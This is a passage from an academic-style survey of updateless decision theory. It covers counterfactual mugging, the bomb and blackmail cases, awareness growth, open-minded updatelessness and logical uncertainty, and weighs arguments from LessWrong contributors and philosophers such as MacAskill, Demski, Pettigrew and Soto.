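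The symmetric game does count against the simple argument for refusing that an agent who knows the coin landed heads should ignore what she would have done on tails. Ignoring it here would cost her $9,900. But it doesn't follow that she should pay in Nesov's original game. In the symmetric game, what she would have done on tails determines how much she receives now, so she can pay entirely for the sake of the self standing in front of Omega. In the original game, only a self who never came into being could have gained from her paying.

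Followers of EDT can therefore pay in one game and refuse in the other without contradicting themselves. After heads, an agent's decision to pay is evidence that she would also have paid on tails. If her decision raises the probability that she would have paid on tails by k, paying is worth 10,000k − 100 dollars more to her than refusing, so she should pay if k is above 0.01. The coin gives her no reason to choose differently on heads than on tails, just as twins in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to choose differently because their rooms were painted different colors. For most agents, k would presumably be far above 0.01.

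Those who think the game supports updateless choice can reply that nothing guarantees the link between the agent's two choices. She receives different inputs on heads and on tails, so she could follow a policy of paying on only one side. One of the inventors suggested weakening the link by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, but this only raises the threshold on tails to 0.02. A follower of EDT would refuse only if her choice on one side told her almost nothing about her choice on the other. Such an agent would do worse than an updateless one on both sides of the coin. The symmetric mugging is a good argument against CDT, whose followers refuse because paying now doesn't cause the prediction about the other side. It works against EDT only for agents who are strangely unpredictable to themselves. The inventor who named the game agreed that paying in it doesn't commit anyone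 to paying in the original.

### Caring about a branch that did not happen

The agent might have a reason to pay in the original game if she cared about the self who would have seen heads. Suppose she values each dollar that self would have received at a fraction c of a dollar of her own. After tails, paying is worth 10,000c − 100 to her, so she should pay if c is above 0.01.

She would then need no new decision theory, like the hitchhiker who cares about keeping promises. But it isn't clear why she should care. Nesov stipulated that the coin fell the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so there is hardly anybody to receive the money. An agent might not care at all about events that never took place, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making.

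Dai's formula, which keeps its original weight on the branch that didn't happen, allows a subtler version of this argument. The weights can be read as measuring how much the agent cares about each way things could have gone, and seeing the coin land tails doesn't obviously give her a reason to care less about heads. On this reading she can pay while certain that she lost the toss, whereas if the weights are probabilities, keeping them looks like a refusal to face facts. But an agent who cares only about the branch she is in isn't confused about the facts either, so UDT no longer gives grounds for calling her irrational. The dispute has become one about values, as the disputes over Beauty's coupons did.

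Schwarz also recommends changing what agents care about, but he would rely on more familiar concerns. A man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit has good reason to refuse to pay, and a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own has good reason to stay silent. If Schwarz had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

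A commenter on *You're Not One "You"* pointed out that the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility depend on how an agent's decisions fit together, whereas an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy. The commenter concluded that her preferences need not take the form of expected utility. Agents who violate the independence axiom can indeed avoid guaranteed losses by carrying out a whole plan. An updateless agent who ranked policies by their worst possible outcome would refuse to pay Omega, because she could lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. Being updateless commits her to the earlier self's ranking, so the case for paying needs a separate argument that this ranking should go by expected utility.

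### Wanting to be someone who pays

A different defense starts from the agent's situation before she meets Omega. When she thinks about how to make decisions, she is partly thinking about how she would like to decide in the future. She expects to do better in future muggings if she pays. She should therefore count it against a way of reasoning if it leads her to want one choice beforehand and make another when the time comes. Once she reasons differently, she won't need to force herself to pay, because paying will seem right to her at the time.

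According to this defense, the two standpoints aren't on a par. We have to judge a decision procedure when we are choosing which one to use, and the earlier self makes that choice. If the later self judges EDT by the expected value of its recommendations given everything she knows, it will pass, because EDT maximizes that quantity.

DiGiovanni agrees that it may be reasonable for an earlier self to convince herself that updateless choice is rational. He sees no conflict with time-slice rationality, because it is a standard for judging decisions, and an agent may meet that standard better by believing something else. MacAskill, like the defenders of CDT in Newcomb's problem, separates the right act from the right sort of person to be. On the view he calls global CDT, one should assess acts, characters, rules and everything else by their expected utility, and these assessments can differ. Defecting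 in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person would cooperate, because other people treat cooperators better.

The later self has a reason to follow the earlier policy only if we add a further premise, that if it is rational to become someone who pays, then it is rational to pay. The wish for a theory that recommends itself gives this premise some support. But an agent who first hears of the game after losing the toss never had the chance to become that sort of person with this game in mind. One reply is that every agent has to adopt the policy at some point, and that someone who refuses in a few games that were already settled, then pays in all the later ones, looks from the outside like someone who made some mistakes and then learned. That is a sensible way to think about an agent who meets predictors many times, but it more or less abandons the claim that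 she should pay in Nesov's case, where she faces only one game.

The gap is easier to see when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega asks the agent to let it cut off her hand, and would have saved her life had the coin landed heads, if she would have agreed to this request. Someone who had half accepted the argument for paying $100 might balk here, although the earlier self could have the same kind of reason for wanting the agent to agree. DiGiovanni adds that some arguments about self-locating belief appeal to the interests of an earlier self when no earlier self existed. The defense doesn't apply in those cases, because there was nobody who could have wanted to become an updateless agent.

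### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known example, the later self must give up her life to follow the earlier policy. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes the box. A long-dead predictor simulated her to forecast her choice. It put the bomb in Left if it forecast that she would take Right, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take Left. It erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. She learns from a note that it forecast Right. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

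The later self knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100, so followers of CDT and EDT take Right. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend Right, because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her, she should take the option with the highest utility. He regards this principle as more basic than any theory of how to handle uncertainty. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such things by saying that a similar principle would hold for near certainty.

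The earlier self has to compare two ways of responding to a bomb, assuming that she would take Left whenever it was empty. Let e be the predictor's error rate and L the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. The expected costs are:

- taking Left despite the bomb: e × L
- taking Right: (1 − e) × $100

If L is $10 million and e is one in a trillion trillion, the first policy has an expected cost of a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar, and the second has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. The earlier self would prefer Right only if burning to death were worse than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Anyone who would cross a road to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of death than the first policy carries. Of a trillion trillion agents who follow the first policy, about one will burn to death, and each of the others will save $100.

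The two selves would agree if the predictor were less accurate. If L is $10 million, for example, the earlier self also wants to take Right when the predictor errs more often than about once in 100,000 cases.

Schwarz's case of blackmail has the same structure. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how people will respond. You are certain you will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". He considers it irrelevant that you would probably have escaped blackmail if you were the kind of person who refuses, since you can no longer choose to escape it. However, if ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a policy of refusing has the lower expected cost only when the blackmailer approaches fewer than about one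 in a million of the people who would refuse. If the blackmailer makes more mistakes than that, an updateless agent also pays the dollar.

MacAskill finds FDT's advice to take Left much more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Demski replies that the advice isn't bizarre. The story includes an error rate, he argues, which implies that things could have gone otherwise, and taking Left is the best policy given those probabilities. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls its construction. We can then judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. He compares MacAskill to someone who objects to a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses.

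Demski's comparison is only partly fair. A gambler who loses a good bet has no further choice to make, whereas the agent who sees the bomb can still save herself for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can leave without paying, and the two sides disagree about whether she should pay anyway. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict about blackmail from premises the other accepts, and the same seems true here. Bomb is still a problem for people who would pay Omega mainly because $100 isn't very much. The ex ante calculation already takes account of how bad it is to burn, so someone who pays Omega and takes Right needs a reason to treat the cases differently.

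The example also depends on what the simulated agent saw, a question raised by a commenter on MacAskill's essay. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, and the predictor would have forecast Left. If the real agent then sees a bomb, the predictor must have made an error, and her response to the bomb did not influence the forecast, so under UDT she should take Right. Her earlier and later selves disagree only if the predictor examined how she would respond to seeing a bomb. In that case she might also wonder whether she is the simulation, but this gives her no reason to take Left if she cares only about herself.

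To take Left despite the bomb, an updateless agent would also need to be extraordinarily confident that the setup is as described. Suppose her prior gives probability d to whoever prepared the boxes putting a bomb in Left no matter what she would do. A policy of taking Left despite the bomb then has an expected cost of about d × L, while taking Right still costs about $100. If L is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if d is below about one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could be that sure of a dead predictor's methods, so with a realistic prior, an agent following UDT would take Right and pay the $100. MacAskill is entitled to stipulate the predictor's accuracy in a thought experiment, but the stipulation removes from her prior the possibilities that would have made her earlier self more cautious.

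## Possibilities the earlier self did not foresee

An updateless agent's choice can depend on what her prior includes, as it did with the bomb and No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If her prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega was above about 0.33, she keeps her $100 when Omega asks for it, even though she knows by then that she hasn't met No-mega.

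Some commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* felt that No-mega was a cheat, since one can invent a predictor to reward anything. One of them added "Metanomega", who pays $10,000 to people who would have paid Omega. If the prior probabilities of No-mega and Metanomega are n and m, the two policies are worth:

- paying: 4,950 × (1 − n − m) + 10,000m
- refusing: 10,000n

If n and m are equal, the two bonuses cancel out, and paying is better as long as there is any chance of meeting Omega. But inventing an opposite for No-mega doesn't make the two equally likely. If n is 0.4 and m is 0.1, refusing still has the higher expected value, $4,000 compared with $3,475 for paying.

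Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a more extravagant example. An agent's prior includes some chance that she was born in Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to behave that way everywhere. If the reward is $1 billion, a prior probability of about five in a million is enough to make an updateless agent on Earth refuse Omega. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will include many such worlds.

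A commenter on Demski's post objected that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards who reward the opposite. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter pointed out that an updateful agent might avoid apples all her life in case a god rewards this after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for UDT, because an updateful agent can at least ignore the lizards once she knows she is on Earth, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight.

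### Which earlier self

Thought experiments usually hide this difficulty. Nesov's story begins after the coin has landed tails, and the reader constructs a prior in which heads was equally likely and no lizards interfere. Demski thinks this step deserves much more study. A real agent would have to learn from experience that predictors like Omega exist and that she is now dealing with one. She would have had many different sets of beliefs along the way, and to use UDT she would have to pick one.

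An agent could use the first beliefs she ever had. When Meacham set out cohesive decision theory, he found the choice to use those beliefs arbitrary. They may also be the beliefs most exposed to lizards.

She could instead use her beliefs at the moment she became updateless, which Macé, Clifton and Kollin call "time 0" in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). This suits people who think of UDT as a commitment, since a commitment is made at a particular time. But it makes her choice depend on when she happened to become updateless. She pays Omega if she becomes updateless a minute before she learns the result of the toss, but refuses if she does so a minute afterward, because tails is then already part of her prior.

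A third option is to reconstruct a prior by asking what she would or should have believed without certain evidence. The date of her conversion then doesn't matter, but she has to decide how much evidence to remove. If she removes too little, she is still certain that the coin is tails, and if she removes too much, she has to treat No-mega and the lizards as real possibilities again.

Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the toss, so her earlier self never considered the offer or made a plan for it. She has to reconstruct the plan that would have looked best beforehand. This is harmless if she just never thought about the game, because her old beliefs about coins and honest predictors still imply that paying would have been the better policy, and she can do the calculation now.

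The difficulty is greater if she had no concept of a predictor. Her old beliefs then contain no probability for one, so any number she supplies is her later self's judgment of what her earlier self should have thought. One can reply that people who study counterfactual mugging consider it in advance, so their earlier selves do have an opinion, but this doesn't help the agent in the story, who had never considered it.

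### Conceiving of something new

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone conceives of a possibility that their prior did not include. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives the example of your opinions about the politics of a friend, Jan. You think Jan is liberal with probability 3/12, centrist with probability 2/12 and conservative with probability 7/12. Then, without learning anything new about Jan, you acquire the concept of a leftist. Conditionalization can't give this fourth possibility any probability, because the probabilities of the other three already add up to 1.

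Reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, keeps the old possibilities in their old ratios. If you give leftist 1/4, the others become 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16. The rule doesn't determine how much leftist should get, and Pettigrew thinks it is wrong even to require that the ratios stay the same. Suppose you had no relevant information and gave liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each. You then discover two kinds of liberal and move to 1/4 for each of the four positions. Liberal is now twice as probable as conservative, although the two were equal before. You might defend this by saying that "it is how I would have assigned my priors" had you known of all four positions from the start.

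Pettigrew also describes a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You hear someone singing in the shower of a shared flat, and think it equally likely to be the landlord or your friend Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until then, "it is Bob" and "it is a tenant" had the same probability. If they had to keep that ratio, the other tenant would have no chance of being the singer. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results, and that we need to consider what attitudes people are disposed to have toward possibilities they haven't thought of.

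The usual arguments for updating don't settle the matter either. In Brown's argument for conditionalization, the earlier self compares rules for revising her beliefs by their expected utility. She can't compare rules for responding to a possibility she hasn't conceived of, because considering it would already make her aware of it. Pettigrew suggests we could treat such a rule as a disposition, which she can have without knowing it. But her prior still assigns no probabilities to the ways her awareness might grow, so she can't use it to work out which disposition is best. He concludes that reason constrains our response to awareness growth much less than it constrains our response to evidence.

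She could also assign some probability in advance to "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Critics say that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a proposition with unknown content. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees. Suppose someone about to unwrap a book has heard of novels and poetry but not of short stories. If they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to expect something that is neither. On this view, awareness grows when a person divides a possibility she already had into finer ones, so a standard Bayesian agent can represent it. But even if she can say how likely something unforeseen is, she still needs a way to decide how to act when it happens.

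### A crazy driver

Macé and colleagues propose a way for an agent to remain updateless while her awareness grows. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but has perfectly predicted her policy. It dares if she would swerve in response, and otherwise swerves. Alice gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever the opponent does, because the opponent will then swerve.

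Suppose there may also be a crazy predictor that dares no matter what she would do, and let p be her prior probability of facing it. If she always dares, she gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one, so her prior expected value is −10p. If she swerves whenever the other driver dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. Always daring is the better policy when p is below 0.1.

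In the interesting version, the possibility of a crazy predictor has never occurred to Alice. She adopts the policy of always daring, certain that her opponent will swerve. When the opponent dares instead, she realizes for the first time that some predictors might be crazy.

Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if she ignores the discovery and carries on with her plan. A closed-minded Alice dares, and crashes if her opponent is crazy. Sometimes a closed-minded agent can't carry on, for example if she discovers partway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned.

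An open-minded agent revises her prior to the probabilities she thinks she should have had at time 0 if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that looks best under those probabilities, among the policies consistent with what she has already done. If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, daring has an expected payoff of −5 and swerving has one of −1, so she swerves.

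Alice's revision of her prior is different from updating on seeing her opponent dare. Suppose she decides that she should have given the crazy predictor a probability of only 0.05. By her revised prior, daring is worth −0.5, which is better than the −1 from swerving, so she dares. She does this even though she knows she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. An updateful agent who saw the opponent dare would swerve to avoid the crash.

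| | Revised prior of 0.05 | Revised prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded Alice | dares | dares |
| Open-minded Alice | dares | swerves |
| Updateful Alice | swerves | swerves |

Open-minded Alice stays consistent as long as her awareness stays the same. Ordinary evidence doesn't move her from the policy that her revised prior favors, even when following it means a crash. But she doesn't always keep to the plan she made. Her earlier self intended to dare in exactly this situation, yet with a revised prior of 0.5 she swerves.

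She also becomes exploitable. A normal predictor that knows about crazy ones can foresee that seeing it dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a second kind of open-minded agent, who revises her policy except where this would let an opponent exploit her. In this game she always dares, which gains her 1 against the normal predictor and loses her 9 against the crazy one, compared with swerving. With a revised prior of 0.5, that lowers her average payoff by 4. They prefer the agent who accepts some exploitation, because she does best by the prior she now endorses.

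### Paying every week

Alice revises her prior because she has thought of something new, but Demski argues that an agent may have reason to revise her prior even if she had thought of everything. He starts with an extended counterfactual mugging. A week after the agent has paid Omega $100, Omega returns with the same offer and explains that it is still using the same coin toss. It will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that she would pay on tails.

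Under UDT, paying is worth $4,950 every week, as it was in the first. After a hundred weeks she has handed over $10,000, and the expected value of paying in those weeks, calculated in advance, is $495,000. Demski suspects that by then many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish about helping a world that never existed.

It isn't obvious why repeated payments should give the agent a reason to stop. She learns nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth, so if she was right to pay at the start, only her patience has changed. A commenter on Demski's post compared the arrangement to a single mugging with recurring payments. Demski came to agree that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition, and thought Lizard World made the case better.

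Demski uses both examples to introduce a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Let Pₜ be the beliefs the agent would have at time t if she had updated on everything so far. At time t she follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) can lag behind t but must keep growing without limit. Suppose it lags by 52 weeks. She pays Omega for the first 52 weeks, and in week 53 the result of the toss enters her prior and she stops. If Omega had tossed a new coin each week, she would have kept paying, because each new toss would be too recent to be included in her prior. She also stops caring about the lizards after a year on Earth.

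This seems a sensible compromise, but she is no longer dynamically consistent, because in the first week she would like to bind herself to pay forever. An imagined critic in the post says that such an agent has a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski answers that an agent with a broad prior might change itself merely out of ignorance, and that no theorem shows that UDT would leave itself unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn in a way that seems bad, but he doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

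He also considers treating the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. A standard solution to bargaining problems maximizes the product of what the parties end up with.

| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
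| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She should pay twice and then stop. Demski grants that the bargain is artificial, since the tails branch only loses by it. The result also doesn't require bargaining, because maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of her wealth. An ordinary updateless agent whose utility was that logarithm would also stop after two payments. The table therefore gives her a reason to avoid ruining herself, but not to distrust her prior.

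### Learning which prior is right

Demski defends revising the prior mainly with an example about an AI. Suppose the designers of an updateless AI can give it any prior and want it to use the human one. They have narrowed this down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI could find out. If the AI gave each candidate half the weight and stayed updateless, the wrong one might lead to disaster, so the designers would want it to learn which prior is right and then use that one. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we don't fully know which prior we endorse.

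This goes beyond the crazy driver, because the AI is aware of both candidates from the start. A commenter on Demski's post replied that ordinary UDT already handles such cases, since the best policy is to find out first and then act on the answer. Demski agreed that this often works. Suppose an AI is equally unsure whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and will find out. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what it should value, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Any other result is worth nothing. Acting on what it finds has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for making rainbows regardless.

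Now suppose, under each set of values, what the AI would have made in the other case also counts. Acting on what it learns is still worth 95, but making rainbows regardless is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies matter.

Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" because, under them, what happens in other branches matters. The commenter wondered whether they make sense. Demski thinks some do, but his argument doesn't depend on it, since a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense that nobody can remove in advance. The critic in Demski's dialogue says that unless reality rules out nosy neighbors and lizards, recommending a prior without them amounts to advising people to be delusional.

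### What a revisable commitment is worth

In the usual game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing out her steering wheel where the other driver can see it. An open-minded agent's commitments are less binding, because she will reconsider when she thinks of something new. Opponents who know this can try to influence what she thinks of. For example, they might act crazy so that she takes craziness seriously. The race to commit first would then become a race to influence what others are aware of.

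Macé and colleagues accept that Alice can lose in this way, but don't think it counts against her. Had she known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a probability above 0.1, she would have chosen to swerve, and a normal predictor would have taken advantage of that too. She also gives up her commitment only in response to possibilities that she thinks she should have taken seriously. She asks what probability she should have given the crazy predictor before the game, and she isn't supposed to count her opponent's daring as evidence. If her answer is 0.05, she dares anyway, and a normal predictor that foresees this will swerve.

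Firm commitments also have dangers. Soto (2024) points out in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents with different priors may settle on policies that clash. For example, two drivers who each start out confident that the other will give way can both commit to not giving way. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments like this before they have thought of, say, an opponent's idea of fairness. They accept that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because others find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take it more seriously.

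A deeper difficulty is that Alice has to separate the possibilities she first thought of when her opponent dared from the evidence she gained about her opponent. Suppose her original prior had included a catch-all, with a probability of 0.05 for some other kind of predictor that might dare. Seeing her opponent dare would then be ordinary evidence for the catch-all, which an updateless agent doesn't use. If she kept her old probabilities for everything she had already considered, the crazy predictor would get at most 0.05, and she would dare. Without the catch-all, seeing her opponent dare counts as awareness growth, and she can give the crazy predictor 0.5 and swerve. It seems wrong for her choice to depend on whether she once set aside a little probability for the unknown.

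A commenter on Demski's post raised a similar objection to learning which prior is right. The commenter argued that what an agent comes to endorse is another fact about the world, with no clear boundary separating it from other facts, and that a predictor could punish her for updating on it just as Omega punishes her for updating on the coin. The commenter concluded that no general rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski replied that in a repeated mugging she can at least accept some offers and collect part of the gain, but the commenter answered that she still has to choose for any single offer.

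A defender of open-minded updatelessness, commenting on Soto's post, suggested a way to proceed without a sharp boundary. If the agent knows of a specific reason why revising her policy would hurt her, such as opponents who would exploit it, she can take this into account, and stopping may be the best choice under her revised prior. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that revising does more harm than good. This is reasonable advice about when to reconsider, but it doesn't help Alice tell whether 0.5 is the probability she should have given the crazy predictor all along, or whether it only seems so because she has just seen her opponent dare.

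## Mathematical facts and the cost of not using what is learned

Alice changed her mind because a new possibility occurred to her, but an agent can also do so by finishing a calculation. In 2009 Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit.

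Before the agent works out the digit, she has no reason to think it more likely to be even than odd, so paying has an ex ante value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. Afterward she knows that the digit is even. Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd, so the branch in which Omega rewards her was always impossible.

### Probabilities for questions with only one possible answer

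Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical fact one has not yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it, because anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic should also be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities as it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices may be wrong, but no trader with limited computing power can exploit them forever.

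A logically updateless agent evaluates policies using the probabilities she had before she finished a calculation. In Nesov's case, she still gives half the weight to the possibility that a digit is odd, even though she has a proof that it is even.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, asked whether UDT requires this. One commenter saw no reason to treat uncertainty about mathematics differently from uncertainty about the world. Suppose a safe contains some ordinary fact about the world, and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer, and solving the problem removes both uncertainties.

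Another commenter thought calculations differ from observations. An observation only locates an updateless agent within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but she can learn from a calculation that some of those worlds never belonged in the collection. She then has reason to evaluate the whole policy differently, so she can't simply look up her instruction. The commenter tentatively concluded that she shouldn't pay.

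### Predicting an impossible response

It is also unclear what Omega predicts when the problem uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega can run a copy of the agent and tell it that the coin landed tails. But if Omega tells the copy that an odd digit is even, the copy can calculate the digit, and if it does so correctly, it will never believe the digit is even.

In a 2009 LessWrong discussion, one contributor used this to argue that an agent who can calculate the digit later should act on the result. She would hand over the money only if she finds that the digit is odd. If it is even, she refuses and loses nothing. If it is odd, Omega's copy of her calculates this and pays, so she gets the $10,000. Before she knows the digit, this policy has an expected value of $5,000, $50 more than always paying.

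Nesov replied that Omega predicts what she would do if the digit were even, not what she would do after calculating it correctly. He imagined Omega editing a copy of her program so that the calculation returns "even" and then running the copy. The edited copy refuses to pay, and she gets nothing.

| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd, and the copy can calculate it | Digit is odd, and Omega makes the copy find "even" |
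|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on finding the digit odd | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The 2009 argument is right about an Omega that lets its copy of her calculate the digit. But that Omega never tests whether she would pay if the digit were even, so its deal is slightly different.

Nesov's editing is easy to describe if a single line of the agent's program calculates the digit. A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega used the parity of 0. To make the agent believe that 0 is odd, Omega would have to change much of what she knows about arithmetic, and different changes could lead to different responses. Nesov granted that this would be much harder but thought the same principle applied.

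A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested comparing proof lengths. If the digit is odd, both "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses" are provable, because a false assumption implies anything. Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. But if the digit is easy to work out, both proofs may be short for reasons that have nothing to do with her, and she might lose the reward as a result.

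The difficulty disappears if she can't check the digit and has to rely on what Omega tells her, or if Omega randomly picks which digit to use. In both cases the digit works like an ordinary coin toss.

### A slow program writes a faster one

Slepnev's argument for paying concerns a program that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face the mugging. The first program only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. By the first program's current probabilities this is a very good bet, so it writes a successor that will pay despite having a proof that the digit is even.

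Slepnev found it startling that the successor must keep making sacrifices for worlds where the digit is different, even though the actual digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

The argument shows what the slow program would want, but that alone doesn't give its successor a reason to pay. The argument also applies only to facts the slow program couldn't settle. As a commenter pointed out, nobody would have accepted such a bet on whether 1 equals 1. Two equally capable successors might therefore have to respond differently to the same digit because one of them had a slower author.

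A successor that pays in the mugging can still do arithmetic. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev proposed that an agent should pay when the mugging uses a digit of pi but should calculate the digit if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. If the agent can choose its side of a $100 bet, calculating first guarantees it $100, while guessing is worth nothing on average.

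Slepnev and the researcher Paul Christiano worked out a procedure with this behavior. It gives weight to several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these contradicts itself and therefore implies every statement, which would make every option look equally good. To prevent this, the procedure samples valid proofs at random, favoring short ones, and uses them to estimate what would follow from each choice. The agent then uses these estimates to choose a program to run next instead of an answer, so it can choose one that calculates the digit before betting on it.

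The procedure depends on how the agent weights the theories. An earlier attempt to construct the weights added axioms one at a time, accepting each only if it produced no short proof of a contradiction. This could get stuck, because sometimes a statement and its negation each produced such a proof.

### Knowing the forecast

More computing power can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. In a version by Drescher, called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent in detail, so it forecasts her choice from a general understanding of how she reasons and how much she can compute. The agent follows UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor.

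The agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast before she chooses. The forecast comes from a calculation with only one possible answer, so she gives it a probability of 1 whichever option she considers. Taking both boxes then seems to gain her an extra $1,000. The predictor can work out that she will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty. She ends up with $1,000, whereas an agent who couldn't simulate the predictor might have treated the forecast as depending on her choice and won $1 million.

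Ignoring observations doesn't help, because she hasn't observed anything. Dai's algorithm used the mathematical intuition subroutine to estimate consequences, and in this case the problem is in that subroutine.

More computing power doesn't always cause the problem. Slepnev devised a formal model in which the agent and predictor search for proofs about each other. Suppose the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the agent uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent can then prove that the closed box will be full if and only if she takes it alone, so she takes only that box. If they swap systems, she can still work out the forecast, but she can't prove within her system that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so she takes both boxes.

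### Soto's trade-off

Soto argued in 2024 that such cases reflect a general trade-off. Learning a fact helps an agent in situations where she needs it, but if she lets her choices depend on it, she may lose the benefits of a policy that serves all her possible selves. The trade-off applies to anything she might work out, including the tenth digit of pi, the trillionth digit and Fermat's Last Theorem.

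Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) finds the same problem in keeping secrets. Someone who has no secret may still be wise to refuse to answer a question, even if people think less of her for it. If she always answered when she had no secret, a refusal would reveal that she had one. Similarly, a poker player reveals less about her cards if she plays some of her strong and weak hands the same way.

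Soto thinks the trade-off matters most when agents bargain. In Alice's game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her opponent will do can expect it to exploit the delay by daring, which leaves her with −1. If she instead commits immediately to daring, her expected payoff is −10 × (1 − s), where −10 is the payoff from a crash and s is her probability that the other driver will give way. Committing is better if s is above 0.9, so two drivers who are each confident that the other will give way can crash. Even thinking about the opponent can hurt a driver, because she may realize that it is likely to dare and then feel she has to give way.

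For each fact, an agent can let her choices depend on it or not, so there are many partly updateless theories between UDT and ordinary EDT or CDT. Soto notes that these theories can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. One might use the tenth digit of pi and ignore the trillionth, while another does the opposite, and neither is more updateless.

One reader suggested that the agent update on everything she works out by calculation but still ignore ordinary observations when she compares policies. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, though she would refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The reader was willing to accept her refusal, since such muggings are probably rare and the agent could sometimes find another way to commit herself.

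Soto objected that there is no sharp boundary between the two. If she reads the digit off a calculator, for example, she learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. Soto also worried that other agents might draw the boundary elsewhere and could then exploit her willingness to learn.

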